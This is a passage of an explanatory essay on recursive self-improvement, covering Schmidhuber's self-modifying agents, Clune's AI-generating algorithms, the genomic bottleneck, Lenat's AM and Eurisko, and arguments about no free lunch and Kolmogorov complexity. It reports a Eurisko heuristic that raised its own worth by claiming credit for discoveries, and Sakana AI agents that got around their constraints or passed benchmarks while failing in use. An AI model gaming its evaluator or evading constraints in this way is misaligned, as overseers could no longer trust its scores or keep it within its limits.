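The rule removes change B even though reward came in faster after it than in the first 100 steps, because the average after A was already higher. Reward earned after C also counts towards A, raising its average from 0.175 to 0.25, so an early change that makes later learning easier becomes harder to remove. The rule thus measures something close to compounding, which testing each change on its own would miss.

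An agent can also learn when to evaluate itself. One instruction postpones the next evaluation until a chosen number of further rewards has arrived, which gives delayed benefits time to appear. But the agent judges each change on a single history, so useless changes will also survive if rewards become easier to get for some unrelated reason. Schmidhuber and colleagues make no promise about how fast the agent improves, and they note that if reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, the rule can be satisfied only trivially. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) presents the Gödel machine as his response to the lack of a guarantee that the surviving changes are optimal.

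In one experiment the agent had to compute five formulas of increasing difficulty, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials to solve the last one, and the agent needed about 10⁸. It made roughly 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 survived. It modified itself much more often soon after the start than near the end, when there was little left to learn. However, the experimenters had arranged the formulas in a helpful order, and they compared the agent with random search, not with an ordinary learning rule given the same sequence.

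A maze experiment separates the effect of reusing solutions from that of the success-story rule more clearly. Plain Levin search took 27.8 million steps to find programs that reached all seven goals. After practice on easier sets of goals, a version that raised the probabilities of instructions from earlier solutions took 289,000 steps, or 230,000 when the success-story rule could undo those changes. Counting all the practice, the rule cut the total by about half, from 1.82 million steps to 873,000, so most of the gain over plain search came from reusing solutions. The rule helped most after the fifth goal, when the policy had become too closely fitted to that goal's shortest solution and undoing some changes made the sixth goal easier to find.

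The best sign of compounding comes from an earlier experiment in which Schmidhuber had an agent travel repeatedly from a start to a goal on a small grid. Its shortest trip stayed at 83 time steps for over five million steps, then fell to 32 within about 2.4 million, after which progress slowed again. Many of the self-modifications that survived had changed the probabilities of further self-modifications. By the end of the run, the agent's average trip took about 80 time steps, compared with 12,637 for an agent that could not modify itself. But the second agent could not learn at all, so the comparison shows that self-modification produced learning but doesn't show that it worked better than a fixed learning rule would have.

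### Learning the architecture, the algorithm and the environment

Schmidhuber's agents started with tasks and instructions that people had chosen. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune argues that researchers should leave as many of these choices as possible to a search. He contrasts such AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as kinds of memory, attention and exploration, and then combine them. Clune thinks combining them could require something like the Apollo program, because dozens or hundreds of parts would interact in ways that would be hard to debug.

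His main argument is historical. Researchers in computer vision spent years designing features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures. From about 2012, networks that learned their own features replaced them and performed better. Algorithms that search for network architectures then beat human designs on two standard image-recognition tests. Clune expects the same to happen to the rest of machine learning, and divides the work into three "pillars":

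- learning the architecture, meaning how the parts of a network connect;
- learning the learning algorithm, for example by training a recurrent network (one that feeds its own state back into itself) whose activity then does the learning on each new task;
- generating the training environments, in an order that suits what the learner can already do.

Clune considers generating environments the hardest and least studied part. An agent that trains by playing Go against itself meets ever stronger opponents, but no amount of Go will teach it to drive or write poetry. Rewarding general intelligence directly would not work either. Selecting bacteria by IQ score, for example, would not make them intelligent, because every bacterium would fail completely and there would be no differences to select on. Clune therefore favours open-ended search, which keeps producing new challenges along with agents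 that can meet them.

His group's POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) does this on a small scale. It starts with an easy obstacle course and a network that controls a walking robot. Once the network does well enough, POET makes a slightly changed copy of the course. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the current networks nor too easy for any of them. The network that does best on the new course continues training there, while training on the old course goes on. POET also sometimes moves networks between existing courses, and a network trained elsewhere often does better than one that had stopped improving. But POET can vary only hills, gaps and stumps, so it cannot create a challenge that needs language or arithmetic.

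Clune gives several reasons why letting algorithms design the learner might be the fastest route to general AI. Such algorithms can use more computing power as soon as it becomes available, small teams can start on them now, and he expects them to need fewer hand-made building blocks. The outer loop, which produces the learner, can be very inefficient as long as that learner needs few examples for a new task. He holds this view with "high uncertainty", since designing AI by hand uses computing power more efficiently and his approach needed more of it than existed when he wrote.

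The historical trend is real, but each of Clune's examples replaced one part of a system while people still designed the others. Searches have since found learning rules too, including DiscoRL and VeLO. But people designed the transformer architecture behind today's language models and wrote most of the text these models learn from. Clune also hasn't settled what an environment generator should be rewarded for. His most promising candidate is to reward it for environments that agents learn faster with experience from earlier ones than from scratch. Without a good reward, the search could keep producing new challenges without ever producing a general learner.

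### The genome as an existence proof

Clune calls learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced human intelligence. This is especially relevant to short programs because the human genome is small. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts it at about 3.2 billion base pairs, with roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Each base pair has four possible values and so takes two bits, which makes the whole genome 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes, uncompressed, and much of that describes parts of the body other than the brain.

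The genome is far too small to list the connections in the brain it builds. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gives about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of each connection takes about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in all. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* instead assumes 10⁴ synapses per neuron and roughly one usable bit per synapse, which gives about 10¹⁵ bits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch between wiring and genome at six orders of magnitude or more, while the two estimates above give a factor of 160,000 to 600,000.

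The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring in full, a limit now known as the genomic bottleneck. On this account, evolution had to find compact rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience. The bottleneck might even be useful, because a genome with no room for the details of one situation can pass on only what helps in many.

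Several groups have put artificial networks through a similar bottleneck. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a deterministic version, in which a small "genomic" network generates all the connection strengths of a larger one, and a stochastic version, in which it generates a probability distribution for each connection. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared networks generated this way with directly trained ones on parity and on a task of matching a current input to an earlier one. The generated networks performed equally well, and their connections were far more compressible. But the generator was trained by gradient descent, the usual method of reducing a network's error step by step, and each network solved only one narrow task. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a small description can be enough, but it doesn't show that evolution can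 find that description or that the resulting network will learn widely.

*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) comes closer to the biological case. Its "genome" contains a few rules for how connections change with experience. Evolution searches for these rules instead of the connections themselves, so a learning algorithm passes through the bottleneck.

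However, the genome is not a complete seed program. It works only inside a living cell, and the environment supplies some of what development needs. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) makes the general point that once the environment provides a cue that a process depends on, the genome no longer has to encode it. An adult brain's wiring also reflects years of experience, so the factor of 160,000 or more includes information from outside the genome.

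It is also not settled how general the learner in the genome is. When researchers rerouted nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part developed features of visual cortex, which suggests that one learning method can work for different senses. But the ferrets saw less well with the rewired cortex than with normal visual cortex, and specialised regions appear in much the same places in different people's brains. The genome may therefore encode much specific bias along with a general method.

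### What evolution paid for the program

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), Eric Baum accepts that the genome is a compact program behind the mind, but argues that evolution could find it only through an enormous amount of computation. In his view, the mind understands the world because evolution compressed vast experience into so little code, and people cannot expect to get the same result by writing down a few good ideas.

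Published estimates of the computation needed to replay evolution are very rough, because they depend on how many animals one counts and how closely one imitates a neuron. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), estimated that replaying a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on biological anchors (2020) used an estimate of about 10⁴¹ operations in total. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three million billion years to complete them.

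Even so, evolution did far better than enumeration would have. With 10⁴¹ steps, universal search would reach only programs of about 116 bits, if each takes a million steps to run. Evolution produced a genome of billions of bits because organisms that were only partly successful still left descendants. The estimates are therefore evidence against bootstrapping with little computation, but they support the general case for guiding the search.

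Clune accepts that evolution took a vast amount of computation but doesn't think a computer has to repeat it all. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and he predicts that abstracting the features of its environments that mattered will save orders of magnitude of computation. If it saved ten orders of magnitude, 10³¹ operations would remain, which would take about 300,000 years on the same computer. Bostrom adds that evolution's success on Earth may mislead us about how likely it was. Observers exist only on planets where evolution produced intelligence, so they would see that it had succeeded on their own planet even if it almost always failed elsewhere.

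### A language model in place of blind mutation

A newer version of the guided-search view keeps most of the evolutionary loop but replaces random mutation with a language model. The model takes a program and its score and proposes a revision meant to score higher, which an evaluator then tests. Most random edits break a program, but the model has been trained on a great deal of human code and text, so its revisions usually run and are often ones a programmer might have tried.

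A language model can greatly shorten the search for a program. Random bits produce a particular 1,000-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If a language model proposes that program once in a thousand attempts, only about ten bits of searching remain, because the model's inductive bias has supplied the other 990. This works only if training has made the right program likely, so it doesn't help with an idea quite unlike anything in the model's training.

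Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in 2026, lists several systems of this kind. In its LLM-Squared project (2024), a language model wrote and refined DiscoPOP, an algorithm for training language models on people's preferences. ShinkaEvolve (2025) solved difficult optimisation problems with 150 samples and produced a new training objective for one type of language model. Choosing the best of 150 independent guesses would supply about seven bits of information. ShinkaEvolve's later proposals build on earlier ones, but most of the information must still have come from the model writing the proposals, the starting program and the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use similar loops.

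Sakana AI also reports that some of these loops drift away from the conditions they were designed for, some changes pass benchmarks but fail in use, and some agents find ways around their constraints. A more knowledgeable program generator still needs a good evaluator, and it may find flaws in a poor one faster than random mutation would.

Using a language model to design the learner also means giving up the short seed. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, about 250 times as much as the human genome. The training program that produced those weights is much shorter, but without a vast collection of human writing to train on, it would produce a model with none of the knowledge that guides the search. The seed must therefore include either the weights or the data.

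That would matter less if the language model were needed only to find the learner. It might write a short program that could then learn widely without the model or its training data, much as a genome no longer needs the billions of years of selection that produced it. Seven bits of search would then have led to a short seed after all. DiscoPOP is short enough to read, but it isn't such a program, because it adjusts a language model that has already learned from human text.

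## The case that self-improving learners stall

The record before language models supports the sceptics. For half a century researchers tried to build programs that would keep improving themselves, but the programs stalled after some gains. Sceptics concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the bootstrap fallacy. Hall agrees with them about the record but asks whether it is a good guide to machines that nobody has built yet.

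Even a compiler designed to make programs faster would soon reach a fixed point, as GCC does, where recompiling itself brings no further speedup. The easiest improvements come first, so later rounds gain less. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) suggests that such a compiler might speed itself up by 20% the first time, 3% the second, and not at all after a few more rounds.

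### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall's first argument for the sceptics is that crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear ceiling. Chimpanzees, for example, will never create even a chimp-level AI. People may have a ceiling too. They learn quickly in childhood, in well-defined phases such as learning to speak, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No human being has ever gone into runaway self-improvement, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks a machine could.

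The argument from experience draws on the history of AI research. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, already listed self-improvement as a topic. Two years later John McCarthy, one of the organisers, proposed the Advice Taker, a program that was supposed to learn from what people told it. It inspired much work on planning and on representing knowledge, but never learned in the general way he had hoped. Hall found that later programs that learned from experience did so only within one predefined area, while the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

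The final argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's preference for some explanations over others. A learner that needs few examples must have a strong bias, so it does badly when the correct explanation is of a kind it doesn't favor. Weakening the bias keeps the learner general, but then it can't handle large problems. On this argument, no usable learner can be universal.

Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, adds several more obstacles. One is that the complexity of the *n*-th version of a self-improving program provably grows no faster than log *n*. Bugs that do no immediate harm can also build up over many versions. A system's complexity may grow faster than its ability to understand itself. And since most changes help with some tasks and hurt with others, the system needs a way to decide whether getting better at chess is worth getting worse at poker.

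He also offers a short proof that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But this assumes that a program can already do whatever it could do after rewriting itself. By the same reasoning, no student learns anything from working through a textbook. Bootstrapping only requires the later version to solve the problem sooner, or from fewer examples.

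Hall himself concludes that self-improving learners need not stall. He thinks the animal argument generalises from brains below some threshold. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than those of modern humans, yet their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, while modern humans kept inventing. His main example of a universal learner, however, is the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memory, age, and may defend a wrong theory for life, but the community replaces both its members and its theories, and Hall sees no upper limit on what it can learn. He gives the same answer to the argument from inductive bias. Individuals often have the wrong bias, but a community can try many biases until one fits. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

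This is a good reply to anyone who claims that unlimited learning is impossible, because science has no known limit. It gives less support to bootstrapping from a short program. Science may still have a limit it hasn't reached, and it depends on instruments and experiments as well as minds. A thousand copies of one program would also share its bias unless something made them differ. Hall himself thought machines would have to reach the level of research scientists, and work in a community, before self-improvement could compound without limit, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than people imagined.

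### AM and Eurisko

Sceptics most often cite AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall finds this ironic, because these programs came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted.

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, began with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to look for a more general version of any property that few things have. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat describes how AM used the heuristics to generate small tasks, each with supporting reasons, and worked on the task with the best reasons. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of known concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers, arithmetic, and the fact that a whole number can be factored into primes in only one way.

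But AM's heuristics never changed. They suited sets better than the numbers it went on to discover, and AM could not find new ones for the new subject. Lenat therefore designed Eurisko to treat heuristics as concepts like any others, which it could study and change. A heuristic in Eurisko is a small program divided into labelled slots. These contain the conditions for using it, the actions to take, a record of its past performance, and a "worth" from 0 to 1,000. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), gives an example of how heuristics alter one another:

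1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic suggested generalising it.
2. A third heuristic did so by replacing AND with OR in one of H12's conditions.
3. The new version passed its first relevance check more often, but turned out to be useful no more often than before.
4. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which forbids replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, did well enough to stay permanently.

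Eurisko could therefore work on improving its own parts. In mathematics it started with about 200 concepts. After 500 hours it had examined another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. For instance, Eurisko found that factoring a number takes much longer than multiplying, and derived the rule that it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. However, it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which were what AM had lacked.

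Eurisko's most famous success was in a tournament of the space-war game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand. Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets, identified how the winner differed from the loser, and turned the differences into rules for designing the next fleet. One rule was that the best value for almost any feature is just short of the most extreme one allowed.

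Most players in the 1981 tournament entered about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost 15 ships and sank 5, which left 81 against 15. Eurisko won the tournament, and the organisers changed the rules. This made many of its old designs illegal, but its more general heuristics still worked, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

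Eurisko had Lenat's help with this. During 1,300 hours of computing, Lenat went through the results every morning, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, every concept at first listed Lenat as its creator, but as the program ran, more and more of them listed one of Eurisko's heuristics instead.

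Many of Eurisko's discoveries about naval warfare were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left 100 after the first hit. It also found a loophole in its own evaluator. A heuristic called H59 reached a worth of 999 by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could change any of the code, including any safeguard, so Lenat had to put some code where they could not modify it.

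### Why the early success did not last

AM defined each concept by a short program that tests whether something is an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checks that the object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. If AM changed "set" to "list" throughout, it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. The programs were in Lisp, which can express elementary mathematical ideas in a few symbols, so small edits often produced meaningful mathematics. Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring short Lisp programs rather than mathematics, and that "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked". Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* also attributes the programs' apparent success mainly to the choice of representation.

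As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits to them succeeded less often. As a hypothetical example, if each line allows 50 edits and a useful change needs two edits together, a two-line definition has about 5,000 pairs to try, while a 30-line definition has more than a million.

Heuristics were harder to edit successfully. Many had conditions or actions more than a page long, and changing them almost always produced useless results. Lenat spent years dividing them into smaller, more specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Useful heuristics then began to appear again. Eurisko proposed some of the new kinds of slot, but Lenat did much of the redesign that its progress depended on.

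Eurisko also stalled eventually. Haase, who wrote a new version called Cyrano, remarked in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) that the hoped-for generation of automated super-mathematicians had never appeared. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain why it succeeded and then failed. Lenat didn't publish the code of either program, which made such studies difficult. AM and Eurisko are therefore good evidence that a self-improver can stall when it outgrows its programming language, but they don't show how far a better-designed one could go. Another of Lenat's experiments is encouraging, because his simulated animals hardly evolved under random mutation but evolved quickly once heuristics learned from earlier generations guided the mutations.

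### No free lunch

In 1996, the mathematician David Wolpert proved a theorem that formalizes the worry about inductive bias. In its setting, a target function assigns one of *k* possible labels to each input in a finite set. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and has to predict the rest. If every possible target function counts equally, all learners have the same average error on the unseen inputs, (*k* − 1)/*k*. With two labels, this is one half, the same as for tossing a coin.

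For example, let the inputs be A, B, C and D and the labels 0 and 1. Two learners see that A has label 0 and B has label 1. One expects the pattern to repeat and predicts 0 for C and 1 for D. The other expects it to reverse and predicts 1 for C and 0 for D. Four target functions fit the labels they have seen.

| True labels of C and D | Correct predictions if the learner repeats (0, 1) | Correct predictions if the learner reverses (1, 0) |
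|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The proof works the same way for any number of inputs. For each unseen input, the functions that fit the training data fall into *k* equally large groups, one for each label. The learner has the same data whichever group the true function belongs to, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for only one group.

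The version for search, which also applies to OOPS, is by Wolpert and William Macready (1997). It covers methods that never test the same candidate twice. If all possible ways of scoring the candidates count equally, the scores of candidates already tested contain no information about the scores of the rest.

The theorem also applies to an outer loop, because it uses past tasks to predict which learner will do well on future ones. If all combinations of tasks were equally likely, past tasks would be no help, and self-improvement could never raise average performance. Yampolskiy uses the theorem to argue that searching all possible designs for a mind is hopeless, because nothing narrows the search.

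The usual reply, which Schmidhuber gave, is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Nearly all functions are patternless. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to give 1,000 inputs one of two labels, and programs shorter than 900 bits can produce fewer than one in 10³⁰ of them. If tasks were drawn that way, no animal could learn anything either.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) developed this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*. They argue that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased towards such data. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and language models favoured simple sequences even before training, when their weights were random. They conclude that one learner can suit many kinds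 of problem, which fits the trend towards using a few types of model across different problems.

This reply defeats the theorem as an argument that general learners are impossible in practice. But a learner can't always discover a simple rule. A good encryption program with a fixed 256-bit key is short, but its output looks random to anyone without the key, and no known learner can predict it in a reasonable time. A general learner therefore needs tasks whose patterns are both simple and reasonably easy to find. Even then, the reply doesn't imply that such a learner could improve itself.

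### Knowledge or a compact core

Lenat decided that his programs had stalled because they knew too little. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that machine learning and automatic programming could not scale up without a large store of knowledge about the world. They reasoned that people understand new things by comparing them with what they already know, so "the more we know, the more we can learn". A doctor, for instance, can think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it.

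In his next project, Cyc, Lenat tried to enter enough common sense by hand for the system to start learning by itself. He was still betting that learning would compound, but only after people had supplied a great deal of knowledge, which is almost the opposite of starting from a short seed program. Liu, in *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work over 40 years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is kinder and considers Cyc a ground-breaking experiment that never fully came together.

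The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the same question in 2008, in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson thought intelligence consists mostly of content, a huge number of separately useful facts and methods. If so, no single insight would let one small project race ahead, because the project would still have to build that content or get it from others. Yudkowsky thought a better basic architecture could matter far more. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a fairly small amount of evolution, yet only humans developed science. He thought Eurisko was merely subcritical, in Turing's sense, and did not prove that self-improvement must fail.

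Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed again in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple architecture can do without the content people have accumulated over centuries. Hanson answered that success at one board game with fixed rules is weak evidence of how much content general intelligence needs.

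Language models partly support each position. The same training method works for law, chemistry and programming, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but the models depend on human writing, as Hanson would have expected. They do refute the idea behind Cyc that people have to enter the content by hand.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published the best-known argument against runaway self-improvement in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Citing the no-free-lunch theorem, he argues that intelligence is always specialised for some range of problems, so nobody can simply increase it. He also argues that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that its surroundings would soon limit what a better brain could do on its own. His third argument is that science already improves itself, because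 its results lead to better instruments and methods, yet he estimates that its progress is only roughly steady even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially. He attributes this to bottlenecks, the difficulty of coordinating more people, and the easier discoveries coming first.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that the theorem is irrelevant in a world with so much regularity, and that human brains have proved general enough to do many things evolution never prepared them for. Human brains also invented the tools and institutions, and a chimpanzee given access to them would not become a scientist. The example of science is harder to dismiss. Better science has not given researchers better brains, whereas better AI research could produce better AI researchers, but this removes only one of Chollet's bottlenecks. If a discovery depends on a year-long experiment, a cleverer researcher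 may design a better experiment but will still often have to wait for the result.

Hall and Chollet both think that communities learn far more than individuals do. From this, Hall infers that a community of machines could improve without limit, while Chollet infers that a single machine could not. Both can be right, and their remaining disagreement is about how fast machines could improve.

### Premises that no longer hold

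Hall's weakest premise today is the one about programming. He pointed out that the obvious way for an intelligent program to extend itself is to write more code, and that automatic programming had "largely disappeared" as a research field. But Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI learned to do well.

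Hall's paper includes a colleague's explanation of why automatic programming had failed. A useful specification is much simpler than the program it describes, so turning the specification into the program can require any kind of knowledge about the world. Language models get much of this knowledge from text. They have also closed the gap Hall saw between narrow programs that learn and general ones that people have to program.

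Lenat found with Eurisko that almost any random change to a large Lisp program caused an error. That also matters less, because language models can make coordinated changes across many files. The missing super-mathematicians have begun to appear too, since AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026.

None of this shows that returns stop diminishing. A system that writes excellent code may still find less to improve in each round, and it may exploit a weak evaluator, as Eurisko's heuristic H59 did. But AM and Eurisko are now poor evidence for a general ceiling, because they stalled when they could no longer make useful changes to programs longer than a few lines.

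## Whether a short program can produce something richer than itself

Sceptics also have a theoretical argument. A deterministic program with no input cannot output anything whose Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the program's own by more than a constant. If a learner's ability depends on how much information it contains, a short seed program can never produce a much better learner than itself.

The bound is easy to prove. Suppose a program *p* prints *x*. The shortest description of *p*, plus a fixed instruction to run the program described, is also a description of *x*. If the instruction takes *c* bits, then

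*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*

For example, a one-kilobyte seed might print a 200-gigabyte file of network weights, but the file's Kolmogorov complexity would be at most about 8,000 bits plus the constant. Nearly all files of that size have a complexity of about 1.6 trillion bits, and the seed cannot print any of those.

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed this among the arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system also gets better at improving itself. A Twitter user called Anton later extended it into a supposed proof, which *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and disputes:

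1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly.
2. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
3. No program can output a program more complex than itself.
4. Therefore no program can output a more intelligent one.

### A million self-rewrites

Step 3 is slightly wrong, as Peter de Blanc showed on the mailing list where Mahoney had posted. A machine could copy itself and add 1 to a model number stored in the copy, which then does the same. The machines in this endless series are all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so at some point a machine must output one more complex than itself.

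Mahoney's later model, the source of the log *n* limit mentioned earlier, shows how slow this growth is. As Yampolskiy summarises it, a goal is a function that scores a program's output, and a program has that goal if its score never falls and keeps rising as the program gets more time. Each program in the series *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, … outputs the next one when given the input −1, and each must improve on the one before. Since nothing enters from outside, anyone who has *P*₁ can reproduce *Pₙ* by carrying out *n* − 1 rewrites. A description of *Pₙ* therefore needs only *P*₁, the number *n* and a fixed instruction:

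*K*(*Pₙ*) ≤ *K*(*P*₁) + *K*(*n*) + *c*

Writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. A million generations can therefore add only about 20 bits, less than three letters take up in a text file. A billion generations can add about 30.

Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. But de Blanc's machines gain the same 20 bits from their model numbers without getting better at anything, so bits gained are a poor measure of improvement. McCabe (2008) replied to de Blanc that a billion computers have a Kolmogorov complexity not much greater than that of one, although they can do far more work.

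Mahoney also defined self-improvement narrowly. In posts quoted by Denis (2008), he counted only improvement that uses no outside information, which excludes machine learning, education and evolution. He conceded that, under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself is no different from one whose output improves with more running time.

### Why the bound says little about ability

Anton's argument fails at step 2, because better predictors are not always more complex. *Contra Anton* gives the example of an ideal predictor like Solomonoff's, which has a short definition. A bad predictor can be arbitrarily complex, because a full description must include its mistakes. In a commenter's example, one program stores a hundred positions of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. A shorter program makes better predictions by computing a parabola from the ball's starting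 position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity.

Another commenter suggests that Anton meant a program that is already the shortest possible at its level of accuracy. In that case, a more accurate program could not be shorter, and the original could not output one that was much longer. This version of the argument holds, but only for a seed with no wasted bits, and people don't write seeds like that.

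Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar case in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, the history of the universe has a complexity of about 500 bits. A single planet has far more, because its description must also include its location. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, it is no more complex than the program. A few million random changes to the winner would make it much more complex, but would probably kill it.

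Yudkowsky also considers a stronger version of the objection. A program can tell whether other programs halt only up to a complexity close to its own, so greater mathematical ability might seem to require more bits. He answers that real programs come nowhere near this upper limit. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could tell whether each machine with up to 50 states halts. Such a machine could therefore improve a great deal before the limit mattered.

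No computable learner, short or long, can learn every computable sequence. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence and always gives an answer, we can build a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program gets every bit wrong, even though the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the program. Solomonoff's predictor is exempt only because no program can compute it. This argument rules out general-purpose learning in its widest sense, but it doesn't rule out a short program that can learn whatever people can learn.

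A seed program that can read data can produce output more complex than itself. The bound becomes *K*(seed) + *K*(data) + *c*, so a terabyte of data could add up to eight trillion bits. This is how a short universal interpreter can run programs of any complexity. McCabe noted that any real device receives very complex input. Some knowledge can come only from data, because no amount of computing reveals how a hidden coin landed or what the French word for bread is.

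A modern version of the objection concerns language models that train on their own output. According to *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that keeps learning to match its own output collapses if the external signal fades, while training anchored to such a signal behaves differently. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had such an anchor because the rules of the game determined who won.

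Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program that trains AlphaZero on one game and a program that trains it on 10²⁰ games differ by a few characters, so the two trained networks have almost the same complexity. Only the second network can play well without more training. A program that already has universal search can improve only its speed, so Denis described self-improvement as finding ways to solve problems with less time and memory.

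### A measure that takes time into account

In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information for an observer with limited computing time. Consider all programs that can, within *T* steps, both generate data and give the probability of any particular dataset. For a source of data *X*, let *P*\* be the program that minimises

(length of *P* in bits) + (expected number of bits needed to encode *X* using *P*'s probabilities)

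The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity of *X*, which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The expected number of bits in the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

The table compares three sources of a million bits. The pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million bits, and the observer doesn't have time to work out the key.

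| Source | Typical Kolmogorov complexity | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | about a million bits | very small | about a million bits |
| 010101… | very small | very small | very small |
| Pseudorandom generator | 256 bits plus the generator | very small | nearly a million bits |

The pseudorandom generator turns 256 unpredictable bits into nearly a million bits that look unpredictable to this observer. A deterministic program can therefore create this kind of information, but the observer can learn nothing from it.

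Computation can also create structure that is worth learning. Conway's Game of Life has a very short rule for updating a grid of cells, yet the grid develops recurring patterns, such as "gliders" that move across it. An observer with enough time can predict a distant state by applying the rule repeatedly, but one with less time has to learn the patterns and what happens when they collide. A program containing this knowledge is longer than the original rule, but it reaches an approximate answer sooner.

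The theorem about how much structure a source can contain guarantees only slow growth. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows as slowly as the structure in Mahoney's model. Finzi and colleagues think that the epiplexity of some data can exceed the length of the program that generated it by any margin, but they have not proved this. The evidence for large gains comes from experiments.

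### Experiments with epiplexity

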